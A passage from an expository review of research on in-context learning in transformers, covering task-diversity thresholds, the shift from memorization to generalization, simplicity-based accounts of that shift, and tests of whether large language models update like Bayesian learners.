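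The angle stayed near 120 degrees in networks with two, three and ten layers, and also when Goddard and colleagues changed the number of coefficients. This is surprising because a cap with a half-angle of 120 degrees covers 75% of the sphere in three dimensions but 94% in ten. If the transition simply required pretraining on a fixed share of all tasks, the angle should have changed with the dimension. Nobody has yet derived the 120-degree value from theory, and it doesn't hold for every problem. The transition came at about 135 degrees in a classification problem. In a small non-linear network with 12 parameters, it came at about 60 or 135 degrees, depending on how the researchers placed the parameters on spheres.

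A Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the cap could not do this. Without noise, ten examples usually determine all ten coefficients. If that vector lies outside the cap, no task in the prior could have produced the context, so the posterior is undefined. Goddard and colleagues therefore use the closest vector inside the cap as the best such a predictor could do. For a 120-degree cap and a task 175 degrees from the pole, the closest allowed vector is 55 degrees from the task. Predicting with it gives an average squared error of 0.85, not much better than the 1 from always predicting zero. The transformer's error on such tasks was low, so it had again learned something broader than its training prior. The researchers leave open which prior, if any, would reproduce its behaviour.

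Networks trained on caps of at least 45 degrees also generalized to vectors shorter than 1, although every pretraining vector had length 1. But Hill and colleagues, cited by Goddard and colleagues, found that transformers fail when the test vectors are at right angles to all the training vectors. A possible reason for the difference is that tasks in a cap, even a small one, vary somewhat in every direction. If all the training vectors lie in a flat subspace, training doesn't require the network to use the part of the input at right angles to that subspace.

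To see how the two kinds of task diversity interact, Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 networks, combining the twelve half-angles with ten list lengths from 4 to 2,048 tasks. They found three outcomes:

- With few tasks, the network fitted the training tasks but did poorly on new ones, even inside the cap.
- With more tasks in a narrow cap, it could learn new tasks inside the cap but not far outside.
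- With many tasks in a wide cap, it could learn new tasks anywhere on the sphere.

Networks trained on few tasks spread over a wide cap performed poorly even inside the cap, probably because the tasks were too far apart. Number and spread therefore can't simply replace each other. Some of these networks generalized with 2,048 tasks or fewer, well below the threshold of more than 16,000 that Raventós and colleagues found for their eight-layer network. But Goddard and colleagues counted a network as successful when its error fell below a fixed cut-off, whereas the earlier threshold marks the number of tasks at which the effect of extra training reverses. The data, networks and noise also differed, so neither number is a general requirement.

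### How many tasks does theory require?

A simplified network makes it possible to calculate the requirement. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, studied a restricted single layer of linear attention, which predicts

ŷ = x′ Γ (X′y / n)

where n is the number of examples in the context. This is one step of preconditioned gradient descent, and pretraining only has to find the matrix of step sizes, Γ, which has d² entries if each task has d coefficients.

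Each task in their analysis appears in a single training sequence. After T tasks, the expected loss exceeds the lowest loss possible for this kind of layer by at most order d²/T, apart from logarithmic factors and a term that shrinks quickly with training. In this worst case, doubling the number of coefficients requires about four times as many tasks to keep the same bound. Far fewer tasks may be enough when the inputs vary mainly in a few directions, because errors in the other directions of Γ hardly affect predictions. Wu and colleagues therefore replace d² with an effective dimension that counts only the directions that matter at a given stage of training. For example, if the variance of the inputs halves from each direction to the next, the bound no longer depends on d.

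The best Γ also depends on the length of the training contexts. Take the one-coefficient case, with inputs and slopes of variance 1 and noise of variance 0.25. After pretraining on contexts of N examples, the best value is

Γ = N / (N + 2.25)

For the examples (1, 0.5) and (2, 1), the true slope is 0.5 and ridge regression estimates 0.476. The layer instead multiplies the average of input times output, here 1.25, by Γ. A layer pretrained on two-example contexts has Γ = 0.47 and estimates 0.59, while one pretrained on 50-example contexts has Γ = 0.96 and estimates 1.20. A single layer of this kind can't adjust for these two inputs being larger than average, and the one pretrained on longer contexts also hardly shrinks its estimate. Wu and colleagues prove that the layer's error is close to that of the best ridge regression when test contexts are about as long as training contexts. At other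 lengths the layer can do worse, no matter how many tasks it was pretrained on.

Their bound does not cover memorization, since no task repeats. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) separate the number of tasks k from the number of training sequences n, so that the same task can recur. They let the number of coefficients d grow without limit, with k and the context length growing in proportion to d, and n in proportion to d². They measure generalization by the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on pretraining tasks. A predictor that does not use the list of pretraining tasks, such as ridge regression, has a gap of zero.

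When contexts are long and training sequences plentiful, the gap without noise is

1 − k/d if k < d, and 0 if k > d

where an error of 1 is what a predictor that always answers zero would get. Noise multiplies the first expression by a constant but doesn't move the transition. We can understand the formula by counting directions. With 50 tasks and 100 coefficients, the pretraining vectors span 50 directions, and none of them has any component in the other 50. The layer learns to ignore these directions because they never matter in training. A new task has on average half of its squared length there, so the layer misses half of the signal. Once k exceeds d, the pretraining tasks span every direction.

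With shorter contexts or less training, the gap shrinks less abruptly, in proportion to d/k, so doubling the number of tasks halves it when there are already many. The number of tasks the memorizing predictor would need to reach a given error on new tasks grows exponentially with d. This contrast matches what Raventós and colleagues found in trained transformers.

The number of sequences, n, affects the error separately. Without a penalty on the weights, the error rises sharply when n is close to d², roughly the number of weights the layer has to learn, and falls again with more data. Lu and colleagues found the same peak in non-linear transformers, also at a number of sequences that grew with d². Some steps in their derivation are plausible but not rigorous, and they support these steps with simulations.

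The theory predicts how the number of tasks needed grows with dimension, but its thresholds are far too low for deep transformers. A transition at k = d means one task per coefficient, while the 12-layer network in the regression experiment needed about 2,000 per coefficient at all three dimensions. This is probably because a single linear layer can't memorize a long list of tasks, since its output depends on the context mainly through one weighted sum of the examples. It only has to learn which directions matter. A deep transformer can come close to the memorizing predictor for thousands of tasks, so it needs a much longer list before it behaves more like the broader predictor. Larger networks have higher thresholds, which is consistent with this explanation.

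### Supplying the prior in the context

Training on a wider range of tasks gives a network the same broad prior for every prompt. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* instead trains the network to infer a suitable prior from extra datasets in the context. The tasks in these datasets come from the same prior as the task to be learned.

The one-coefficient example shows why this helps. Suppose the context so far has one example, (1, 0.5), with noise variance 0.25. If the prior for the slope is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the posterior mean is 0.40. If the earlier datasets instead have slopes scattered around 3, again with variance 1, then the prior mean is 3 and the same example gives a posterior mean of 1.00. After the second example, (2, 1), the two estimates are 0.476 and 0.619.

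In the main experiments, tasks have eight coefficients, and the context starts with 20 datasets of 50 examples each. For every training sequence, a program draws a prior, such as a Gaussian with a mean between −8 and 8. It then draws 21 tasks from this prior, 20 for the extra datasets and one as the target. The network learns to predict the target task's outputs. The right comparison is a hierarchical Bayesian predictor, which infers the prior from the 20 datasets and then the target task from that task's examples.

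In linear regression, the transformer's predictions closely matched this reference at every context length for priors within the training range. A version that received only the target examples was consistently worse. For means outside the range from −8 to 8, the transformer did better on short contexts than the hierarchical reference, whose prior excluded those means.

To test whether the network wrongly treated the extra datasets as more examples of the target task, the researchers kept five target examples fixed and changed only the extra datasets. The network's predictions stayed much closer to those of a Bayesian predictor given the true prior than to those of one that pooled all the data into a single task. The network had therefore learned to use the extra datasets as information about the prior.

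The range of training still sets a limit, but here it is the range of priors. The tests used Student's t-distributions, whose tails become heavier as the degrees of freedom decrease, making very large coefficients more common. A network trained only with about 20 degrees of freedom still worked well at 2.7. At 1 and below, where the distribution has no well-defined mean, good predictions required training with heavier tails. The hierarchical Bayesian predictor showed almost the same pattern when its assumptions covered the same range.

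Real data are a harder test because no one knows whether the extra datasets share a prior with the target. The paper used climate records to predict air temperature from place, time and elevation, with extra datasets from the same region at other times. When the training data covered all of 2019, two extra datasets lowered the average log loss on held-out 2019 data from −2.02 to −2.33. Lower is better, and log loss can be negative for continuous outcomes. The improvement was the same size on data from 2020.

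The result reversed when training used only the first half of 2019 and testing used the second half. Adding the extra datasets raised the log loss from −0.39 to 7.13 and the average squared error from 0.007 to 1.254. The network with extra datasets had done better on the validation data, from two weeks at the end of the first half. The extra datasets did much less harm to a version designed to ignore their order, but they still worsened its log loss on the second half of the year. Relationships between the datasets that helped in one season evidently made predictions worse in the next.

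### What a wider prior costs on familiar tasks

The generalizing predictor's prior includes tasks that never occurred in pretraining, so it does worse than the memorizing predictor when a task does come from the pretraining list. In the earlier example with slopes +1 and −1, if the true slope is +1, two examples with inputs of 1 and 2 and noise of variance 0.25 almost always let the memorizing predictor pick the correct slope, and its average squared error is close to zero. Ridge regression, whose prior allows any slope, has an average squared error of 0.048 in the slope. With ten times as many examples of the same kind, this error falls to 0.005. The extra error from an unnecessarily wide prior therefore shrinks as the context grows, whereas the memorizing predictor's error on a slope of 0.5 does not.

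The memorizing predictor's advantage over ridge regression also shrinks as the list of pretraining tasks grows. In the regression experiment with eight coefficients, one output can carry at most about 2.5 bits of information about the task. Identifying one of 64 tasks takes 6 bits, or about three examples, and identifying one of 16,384 takes 14 bits, or about six. After six examples, there are still fewer examples than unknown coefficients, so the memorizing predictor has a real advantage. With 2²⁰ tasks, identification takes about eight examples, as many as there are coefficients, and much of the advantage is gone.

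Raventós and colleagues found that as the number of pretraining tasks increased, their transformers' error on those tasks rose above the memorizing predictor's and approached that of ridge regression. The difference between the two predictors shrank as the number of tasks grew, but the transformers moved to ridge regression well before that difference disappeared.

In the experiments with spherical caps, a wider spread of pretraining tasks had the same drawback. On short contexts, the networks trained on narrow caps were more accurate inside their caps than ordinary least squares, which makes no assumption about where the task lies. The networks trained on wide caps performed similarly to least squares at all context lengths, so they lacked this early advantage. Goddard and colleagues also found that, after enough examples, the network trained on the narrow 15-degree cap was less accurate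 than least squares, even on tasks inside its cap.

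## Why does a model learn a broader prior than its training tasks contain?

Many networks behave like the generalizing predictor even though the memorizing predictor would give them a lower training loss. Limited capacity might explain why a network fails to memorize, but capacity alone doesn't explain why it learns this rule rather than one of the many others that also do slightly worse than memorizing. It also can't explain why some networks generalize first and memorize the same tasks later, without any change in size.

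### Generalizing first, memorizing later

This return to memorizing is called transience. Chan and colleagues observed it in 2022, and Singh and colleagues popularized the idea in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023). Their networks had to label an item after seeing labelled examples. At first the networks copied the label of the matching example, which also works for new items. After much longer training, they relied on labels stored in their weights and could no longer handle new pairings of items and labels. Panwar and colleagues later saw the same pattern in regression, where the error on new tasks fell and then rose again.

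*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) followed this process in two-layer networks. Each task had eight coefficients, and the number of pretraining tasks ranged from 1 to 32,768.

| Pretraining tasks | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | Straight to memorizing |
| 6 to 8 | Partway towards ridge regression, then memorizing |
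| 16 to 128 | Close to ridge regression, then memorizing |
| 182 to 256 | Towards ridge regression, then partway back |
| 362 or more | To ridge regression, with no return |

The networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks eventually memorized their task lists, so they had enough capacity to do so. They still spent part of their training near a rule with a higher training loss.

Some explanations apply only to labelling tasks. In a model by Nguyen and Reddy, copying from the context develops faster than memorizing. In another, by Chan and colleagues in 2024, copying is at first more accurate for rare classes but loses this advantage once the network has seen enough examples of them. But transience also occurs in tasks with nothing to copy, which suggests a more general cause.

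### A prior over predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose that training trades accuracy against simplicity. The memorizing predictor fits the training data better, but it is more complex because it contains the whole list of tasks. If a network starts with a preference for simple predictors, it should generalize until the evidence for memorizing outweighs this preference. They tested the idea in three settings:

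- **Urns.** Each task is an urn with its own mix of ball types, and the network predicts the next ball. The memorizing predictor works out which training urn the balls probably came from. The generalizing predictor counts the balls of each type and adds one imaginary ball per type.
- **Regression.** The two predictors are the same as in the work of Raventós and colleagues.
- **Classification.** The context contains noisy items with labels of 0 or 1, then another noisy copy of one of the items, without its label. The memorizing predictor ignores the context and recalls the labels of similar training items. The generalizing predictor copies the labels of similar items in the context.

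They model the network's output as a mixture of the two predictors:

prediction = w × memorizing prediction + (1 − w) × generalizing prediction

In the earlier regression example, the memorizing predictor estimated a slope of 1.00 and ridge regression estimated 0.476. A network with w = 0.5 would estimate about 0.74.

The weight w is the posterior probability of the memorizing predictor after training, and it equals 1/(1 + e^(−η)). Here η is the log-odds in favour of memorizing:

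η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- N is the number of training steps.
- ΔL is the loss advantage of memorizing, which is the generalizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing predictor's.
- K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, in bits.
- β controls how strongly the network penalizes complexity.
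- α controls how quickly the value of further training declines. At α = 0 every step counts equally, and as α approaches 1 later steps count for very little.
- γ sets the overall scale of the evidence and depends on details such as the batch size.

The formula applies Bayes' rule to predictors instead of tasks. The posterior odds between two predictors equal their prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the training data. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum.

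The first term is the evidence. If each step counted as one full observation, N steps would favour memorizing by N × ΔL. Neural networks use their data less efficiently, and the gap between their loss and its final value usually shrinks in proportion to 1/N^α. The sum of 1/n^α over the first N steps is roughly proportional to N^(1−α), which Wurgaft and colleagues use as the effective number of observations. This is a modelling choice that nobody has derived from gradient descent.

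The second term, the complexity penalty, comes from a prior that gives a predictor of complexity K a probability proportional to 2^(−K^β). When β is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the prior probability.

Memorizing takes over when the two terms are equal and η is zero. If C is the whole complexity penalty, solving for N gives

N* = (C / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

For example, suppose C = 20, γ = 1, ΔL = 0.1 and α = 0.5. Memorizing then takes over after 200² = 40,000 steps. Its weight is below 0.0001 after 10,000 steps, 0.06 after 30,000 and 0.91 after 50,000, so most of the change happens in a fairly short part of training.

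Adding tasks makes the list longer, which raises C, and makes the two predictors more alike, which lowers ΔL. If C rises to 30 and ΔL falls to 0.05, the takeover comes after 360,000 steps. If training stopped at 100,000 steps, the first network would show transience and the second would appear to generalize stably. The same formula can therefore account for both transience and a task-diversity threshold.

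### How well the formula fits

For each combination of settings, such as context length and network width, Wurgaft and colleagues trained 11 small transformers on between 4 and 4,096 tasks. They fitted α, β and γ to the networks' predictions at 80% of the combinations of task number and training time, and kept the other 20% for testing. They estimated each predictor's complexity independently of the networks, by compressing its code and stored data with four standard programs and using the smallest file size.

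They also measured each network's position between the generalizing predictor, at 0, and the memorizing predictor, at 1. The formula's weight w should match this position, although they didn't use the position to fit the parameters.

| Setting | Match with the network's predictions | Correlation between w and measured position |
|---|---|---|
| Urns | Rank correlation 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Regression | R² 0.97 | 0.99 |
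| Classification | Agreement 0.92 | 0.98 |

These are averages over 72 sets of 11 runs. All three parameters were necessary. Without α, the formula predicted memorization much too early, and without β, it penalized complexity far too heavily.

Networks with wider feed-forward layers memorized more. The formula represents this with a smaller β, which fell exponentially as width increased. This agrees with Raventós and colleagues' finding that widening a small network raises its threshold. However, Wurgaft and colleagues estimated β from the networks' behaviour at each width, so the formula describes the effect of width but did not predict it.

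The fit has other limitations. The formula doesn't apply at the very start of training, when it would predict that an untrained network generalizes perfectly. In three of the classification set-ups, the compressed files for the two predictors were about the same size when there were few items, but the networks clearly tended to memorize, so the researchers multiplied the generalizing predictor's code size by five to improve the fit. Those three set-ups therefore provide only weak evidence for the complexity measure.

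### Does generalization last?

Raventós and colleagues concluded from their longer runs that generalization is permanent above the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues argue instead that a large number of tasks only delays memorizing. For any finite list of tasks, memorizing has at least a slightly lower loss than generalizing, so in their formula the model eventually memorizes them.

Their evidence against Raventós and colleagues comes from regression networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks. Over 100,000 steps, these networks moved closer to both the generalizing predictor (ridge regression) and the memorizing one, but they approached the memorizing one faster. Suppose a network starts 2 units from ridge regression and 9 from the memorizing predictor, then moves to distances of 1.5 and 7.5. It is now closer to ridge regression, which is what Raventós and colleagues measured. But it started 7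 units closer to ridge regression than to the memorizing predictor, and now it is only 6 units closer.

Wurgaft and colleagues call this a refutation. It shows that a network can approach ridge regression while still drifting towards memorizing in relative terms, but not that the drift will continue until memorizing predominates. These networks were also smaller, and trained on far fewer tasks, than the ones Raventós and colleagues studied above their threshold.

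Longer runs in the urn setting are better evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a network on 256 urns for 2 million steps and another on 512 urns for 10 million. As their formula predicts, the time before memorization took over grew faster than the number of tasks. But the last two takeovers came later than predicted, so the formula underestimates how long generalization lasts.

Some networks also stalled partway to the memorizing predictor when the learning rate (the size of each weight update) stayed constant, although the formula predicts that they would reach it. Lowering the learning rate during training helped, but not reliably. In regression, it worked when the learning rate took 500 steps to build up at the start but failed when it took 5,000.

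The disagreement matters less for very long lists. If the two predictors give nearly the same answers, ΔL is close to zero and the takeover time can exceed any realistic amount of training. Generalization is then permanent in practice, even if Wurgaft and colleagues are right.

### Two other accounts of simplicity

Carroll and colleagues reach a similar trade-off through singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian inference in models where many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. In this theory, the posterior over weights favours the solution with the lowest value of

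nℓ + λ log n

where n is the number of training samples and ℓ is the solution's average loss. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures complexity as a kind of effective number of parameters. It is small if the weights around a solution can vary in many directions without much effect on the loss.

The first term grows faster than the second, so a more accurate but more complex solution eventually wins. For example, if memorizing has a λ that is 10 higher and a loss that is 0.001 lower, it takes over after about 117,000 samples. Halving the loss advantage raises this to about 248,000, slightly more than double. In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues with α = 0.5, the same change would quadruple the takeover time. The two accounts therefore differ on how quickly the delay should grow as the loss advantage shrinks, although Carroll and colleagues use theirs only for qualitative predictions.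 The theorem behind their account describes exact Bayesian inference over weights, whereas networks learn by gradient descent.

The account was tested by estimating λ from how much the loss increased after small random changes to the trained weights. For networks that memorized, λ rose with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression around where transience began. The difference in loss between the two predictors shrank at the same time. With very few tasks, memorizing was both simpler and more accurate, which explains why those networks went straight to memorizing.

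Two results fit the theory less well. The estimates of λ stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, perhaps because the networks only partly matched the memorizing predictor. The theory implies that every network should eventually stop behaving like ridge regression, but those trained on 362 or more tasks never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including limited capacity, too little training and a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference.

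*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) starts from data compression. In prequential coding, a sender transmits data one item at a time and encodes each item with a model fitted to the earlier ones. Each item's code length in bits is the model's log loss on it, so with the uniform coin prior, two heads and then a tail take 1 + 0.58 + 2 = 3.58 bits. Training a network to predict the next token is therefore the same as training it to compress sequences.

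*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) explains that the receiver also gets the final model without any extra bits, because it can apply the same learning procedure to the data it has received. The code length therefore covers both the data and the model inferred from them, so next-token training favors networks that infer simple models from short contexts.

Elmoznino and colleagues compared ordinary training with training a network to predict labels that were already in its context. Given 15 noisy examples from a line or a cubic curve, the network trained on labels already in its context overfitted with higher-degree polynomials, while the ordinarily trained network inferred curves closer to the true ones. On long contexts, both networks had the same error.

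This result is about the simplicity of what a network infers from one context, whereas the choice between memorizing and generalizing is about the learning procedure in its weights. On the training tasks, the memorizing predictor has the shorter code. Generalizing can have the shorter total code only if we also count the bits needed to describe the procedure itself. For example, if a list of tasks takes 5,000 bits to store and saves half a bit per sequence, the savings equal the storage after 10,000 sequences. Before that, a generalizing procedure is the better choice.

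This is the same trade-off, but the training loss doesn't include the 5,000 bits, so the preference for a simple procedure must come from the architecture and gradient descent. Elmoznino and colleagues cite evidence that gradient descent favours simple solutions. They regard compression as more general than the Bayesian account because it also covers networks that are not Bayes-optimal. But without a way to measure the procedure's complexity, they can't predict when a network will start to memorize.

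### When the tasks change during training

*Temporal Task Diversity* (Effiezal Aswadi, Britton and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of changing the tasks during training. In one experiment, every regression task drifted slightly at each step. In another, new tasks replaced old ones at random times. Faster change lowered the task-diversity threshold in both. With 32 tasks that were fixed or drifted slowly, networks behaved like the memorizing predictor for the current tasks. With faster drift, they behaved more like ridge regression.

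The slowly drifting tasks are a problem for the idea that training acts like Bayesian inference over predictors, because Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whatever order the evidence arrives in. Over a long enough run, the drifting tasks cover the whole Gaussian distribution, so a Bayesian choosing one fixed predictor for all the data should choose ridge regression. The networks instead followed the current tasks for hundreds of thousands of steps. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues therefore reject Bayesian model selection as an explanation of their results.

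The total number of tasks cannot explain the results either. Many networks saw more distinct tasks during training than the threshold at which networks trained on a fixed list stop memorizing, but they still memorized the current ones. The two remaining explanations are that the network may respond to the number of tasks it has seen recently, or that gradient descent may favour rules that stay correct as the tasks change. The researchers suggest cycling through a fixed pool of tasks to distinguish between them, because this would keep changing the current tasks without adding new ones.

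One could save the Bayesian account by giving older evidence less weight. But this would add another assumption about how quickly that weight declines, which would need its own test.

### Does a prior over predictors rescue the word "Bayesian"?

When Raventós and colleagues call their networks non-Bayesian, they judge them only against the list of training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that whether a network counts as Bayesian depends on the assumptions. A learner with a strong initial preference for simple predictors, and too little evidence to overcome it, can be right to generalize even though memorizing would give a lower training loss. The two groups largely agree about the networks' outputs but disagree about whether "Bayesian" refers only to the prior over tasks or also to a prior over predictors.

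The second use, a prior over predictors, explains something only if it limits what we should expect to see next. Otherwise it could fit any result. We could say a network has a weak preference for simplicity if it memorizes early and a strong one if it memorizes late.

It does so to some extent in the work of Wurgaft and colleagues. The same three parameters have to fit 11 training runs, and they also predict combinations of task number and training time that the researchers left out of the fit. Estimating a separate weight for every combination would often have required more than 900 parameters. The formula also correctly predicted that the takeover time would grow faster than the number of tasks. But the correction by a factor of five was added after the fact to make the formula fit, and the formula doesn't account for the networks that stalled or for memorizing when tasks drift slowly.

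Prompts from new tasks would provide a further test. A Bayesian unsure which of two priors was right would also use the prompt to judge between them. For example, a sequence with 60 heads in 100 flips is about 8,500 times more probable under the uniform coin prior than under the narrow one, so it should shift a lot of weight towards the uniform prior. In the formula, however, the weight depends only on training and is the same for every prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula only to sequences from the training tasks and say that extending it to new tasks is an important next step. If the weight changed with the prompt, this would suggest that the network treats the two priors as competing hypotheses.

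### What the exact posterior can predict

Some surprising generalizations follow from the exact posterior over the training tasks, so they don't require a broader prior. In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) trained small transformers on large but finite sets of functions, for which they could compute the exact posterior. A transformer trained only on functions with a single sudden step produced smooth curves, because the posterior averages over many possible positions of the step. Another, trained on sloping lines and horizontal waves, could fit a gently sloping wave, but no training function had this shape. The exact posterior makes the same prediction as the transformer, though earlier work by Yadlowsky and colleagues had suggested that this kind of combination was not possible.

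An answer that no single training task would give is therefore weak evidence for a broader prior. We first need to check whether the memorizing predictor gives the same answer, as Raventós and colleagues did for their regression networks.

An average of one upward and one downward step could fit a bump perfectly, but the posterior gives both steps little weight because each alone fits part of the data badly. The posterior's prediction is therefore much flatter than the bump.

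When the prior excludes the true task, a Bayesian prediction can be good at first and then get worse with more data. Müller and colleagues consider a prior with only two coins, with biases of 0.3 and 0.6, when the actual coin is fair. If the two coins have equal prior probability and the flips are half heads and half tails, the predicted probability of heads starts at 0.45. It is 0.498 after 10 flips, very close to the true value of 0.5, but 0.60 after 100 flips.

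Even when the exact posterior exists, a network may not match it. In the experiment with upward and downward steps, the transformer matched the posterior on likely data. As the data became less likely under the prior, it shifted to predicting values close to that of the nearest example. The type of transformer used there also can't count identical inputs, so it can't match a posterior that depends on such counts.

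Networks are even less predictable on inputs that never occur in training. Müller and colleagues trained 100 simple networks to classify only the inputs 0 and 1. The networks' predictions between these values varied widely with their random starting weights. Adding a little noise to the training inputs gave the networks examples in the gap and made their predictions much more consistent.

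## Do large language models update as a Bayesian would?

Large language models are harder to test than small networks because nobody knows their priors. For example, a language model's predictions about coin flips depend on how people write about them, and people don't report heads and tails in the proportions in which they occur.

The wording of a prompt is also evidence. A Bayesian learner trained on web text would use the words around the flips to infer what kind of document it was reading, such as a statistics exercise or a story about a gambler. Two descriptions of the same ten flips could therefore justify different predictions. Even the order of the flips might matter, since a story may build up to a surprise.

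Most models in use have also had further training, including instruction tuning on examples of requests and good replies. The argument from next-item loss covers only pretraining. After instruction tuning, a model's probabilities need no longer match the frequencies in any body of text.

Researchers therefore test properties that Bayesian updates should have under a wide range of priors:

- **Direction.** Evidence for a hypothesis raises its probability.
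- **Calibration.** The probability changes by the right amount.
- **Coherence.** The model's probabilities fit together. For example, its posterior follows from its own prior and likelihoods.
- **Order invariance.** Shuffling exchangeable data changes nothing.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, if some evidence should multiply the odds by four and the model only doubles them, it updates in the right direction but by too little.

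### An early negative result

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested coherence through the martingale property, which they could check without knowing a model's prior. They gave each model some data, had it generate many continuations and checked whether the average generated value drifted. They also checked whether the relationship between two generated values depended on how far apart they were, which it shouldn't for exchangeable data. They compared both results with the 95% range for samples from an exact Bayesian predictor.

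The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4.

| Data | Items in the prompt | Items generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins with biases 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the Bayesian range, except GPT-4 at 0.3 and 0.5 |
| The same coins | 50 | 100 | More frequent deviations |
| Gaussian numbers with mean −1 | 100 | 50 | Clear deviations in every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
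| Short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses | 80 | 40 | Deviations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

Another test measured uncertainty by how much the share of heads varied from one continuation to the next. For a Bayesian, this spread should roughly halve when the number of flips in the prompt quadruples. It shrank more slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after few flips. Mistral 7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

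Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian. This is fair if the hypothesis means exact inference on exchangeable data, but the long coin runs are weak evidence against an approximate version. If a model had a 1% chance of an error at each generated flip, 22% of the 25-flip continuations and 63% of the 100-flip continuations would contain an error. Falck and colleagues recognize this problem, so they kept most continuations short and removed outliers. The Gaussian results are harder to explain this way. A Bayesian learner that gave some probability to documents in which order matters could also fail these tests, even though the test data were exchangeable.

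Newer models have since replaced all of these. Falck and colleagues also suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 did worse on the coin task than the larger GPT-3.

### Poor starting points

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion a year later in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They used open models such as Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2, along with their instruction-tuned versions. They first asked the models for a coin flip in 50 different wordings, with no earlier flips in the prompt, and every model favoured heads.

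Stating the coin's bias in the prompt made little difference to the models without instruction tuning, which generally kept giving heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Showing them flips worked much better, with just three bringing their predictions noticeably closer to the true bias, although a gap remained after 100.

A poor prior can produce this pattern even if every update is correct. Suppose the prior is equivalent to having seen seven heads in ten flips, but the coin actually lands heads with probability 0.2. The predicted probability of heads starts at 0.70, then falls to 11/30 = 0.37 after 4 heads in 20 flips and to 27/110 = 0.25 after 20 heads in 100.

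To examine the updates themselves, Gupta and colleagues used sequences of 100 flips in which the bias changed from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. They fitted a rule that multiplies the old counts of heads and tails by a discount factor γ before adding each new flip. If γ is 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating for a coin whose bias is fixed. If γ is smaller, older flips count for less, and the total weight of all flips cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ).

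| Model | γ, base version | Maximum weight in flips | γ, instruction-tuned | Maximum weight in flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Gupta and colleagues describe the models as performing local Bayesian updates with a slight discount. That fits the base version of Llama, but not a model whose memory is worth only 1.4 flips, which is too short to estimate any bias. They also write that instruction tuning generally lowers γ, which is true of Llama and Gemma but not of Mistral. However, the coin's bias did change in this test, so it was reasonable to give more weight to recent flips, as a Bayesian that expected occasional changes would.

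Larger models in the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, didn't start with better priors, and the largest mostly made worse use of the coin flips than the smaller ones did.

### How many examples does a low prior need?

If a prompt poses an unusual task, the model may need several examples before that task outweighs more common ones. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this idea into a formula for the probability that a model gives to the correct next example after n examples:

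p(n) = [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn)]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- ρ⁺ is the prior probability of the task that the examples come from, and ρ⁻ is the prior probability of the alternatives.
- P⁺ is the probability of a correct example under that task, and P⁻ is its probability under the alternatives.
- K is the learning efficiency, or the number of Bayesian updates that one example is worth.

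This is the posterior predictive for two competing hypotheses, assuming every example carries the same amount of evidence. Each example multiplies the odds in favour of the task by (P⁺/P⁻)^K.

For instance, let P⁺ = 0.8, P⁻ = 0.4 and K = 1, so that each example doubles the odds in favour of the task. With a prior of 0.01, the odds start at 1 to 99, and seven examples raise them to 128 to 99, just past even. With a prior of 0.0001, the odds start at 1 to 9,999, and passing even odds takes 14 examples.

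| Examples | Posterior, prior 0.01 | p(n), prior 0.01 | Posterior, prior 0.0001 | p(n), prior 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.0001 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| 14 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 21 | almost 1 | 0.80 | 0.995 | 0.80 |

Making the prior 100 times smaller therefore delays the same rise by about seven examples. Setting K = 2 would halve all these example counts.

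Arora and colleagues first fitted the formula to small networks they had trained on the kind of synthetic text Xie and colleagues used, drawn from five equally common sources. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as they should be. When the team fitted only the first 5% of each learning curve and predicted the rest, the typical error was 4.9% of the average probability, compared with 6.2% for a power law and more for two other formulas.

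The advantage disappeared in seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. All four formulas had average errors between 16% and 17%, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. So a good fit to the learning curve is little evidence that a model is Bayesian, and Arora and colleagues don't claim that these models are.

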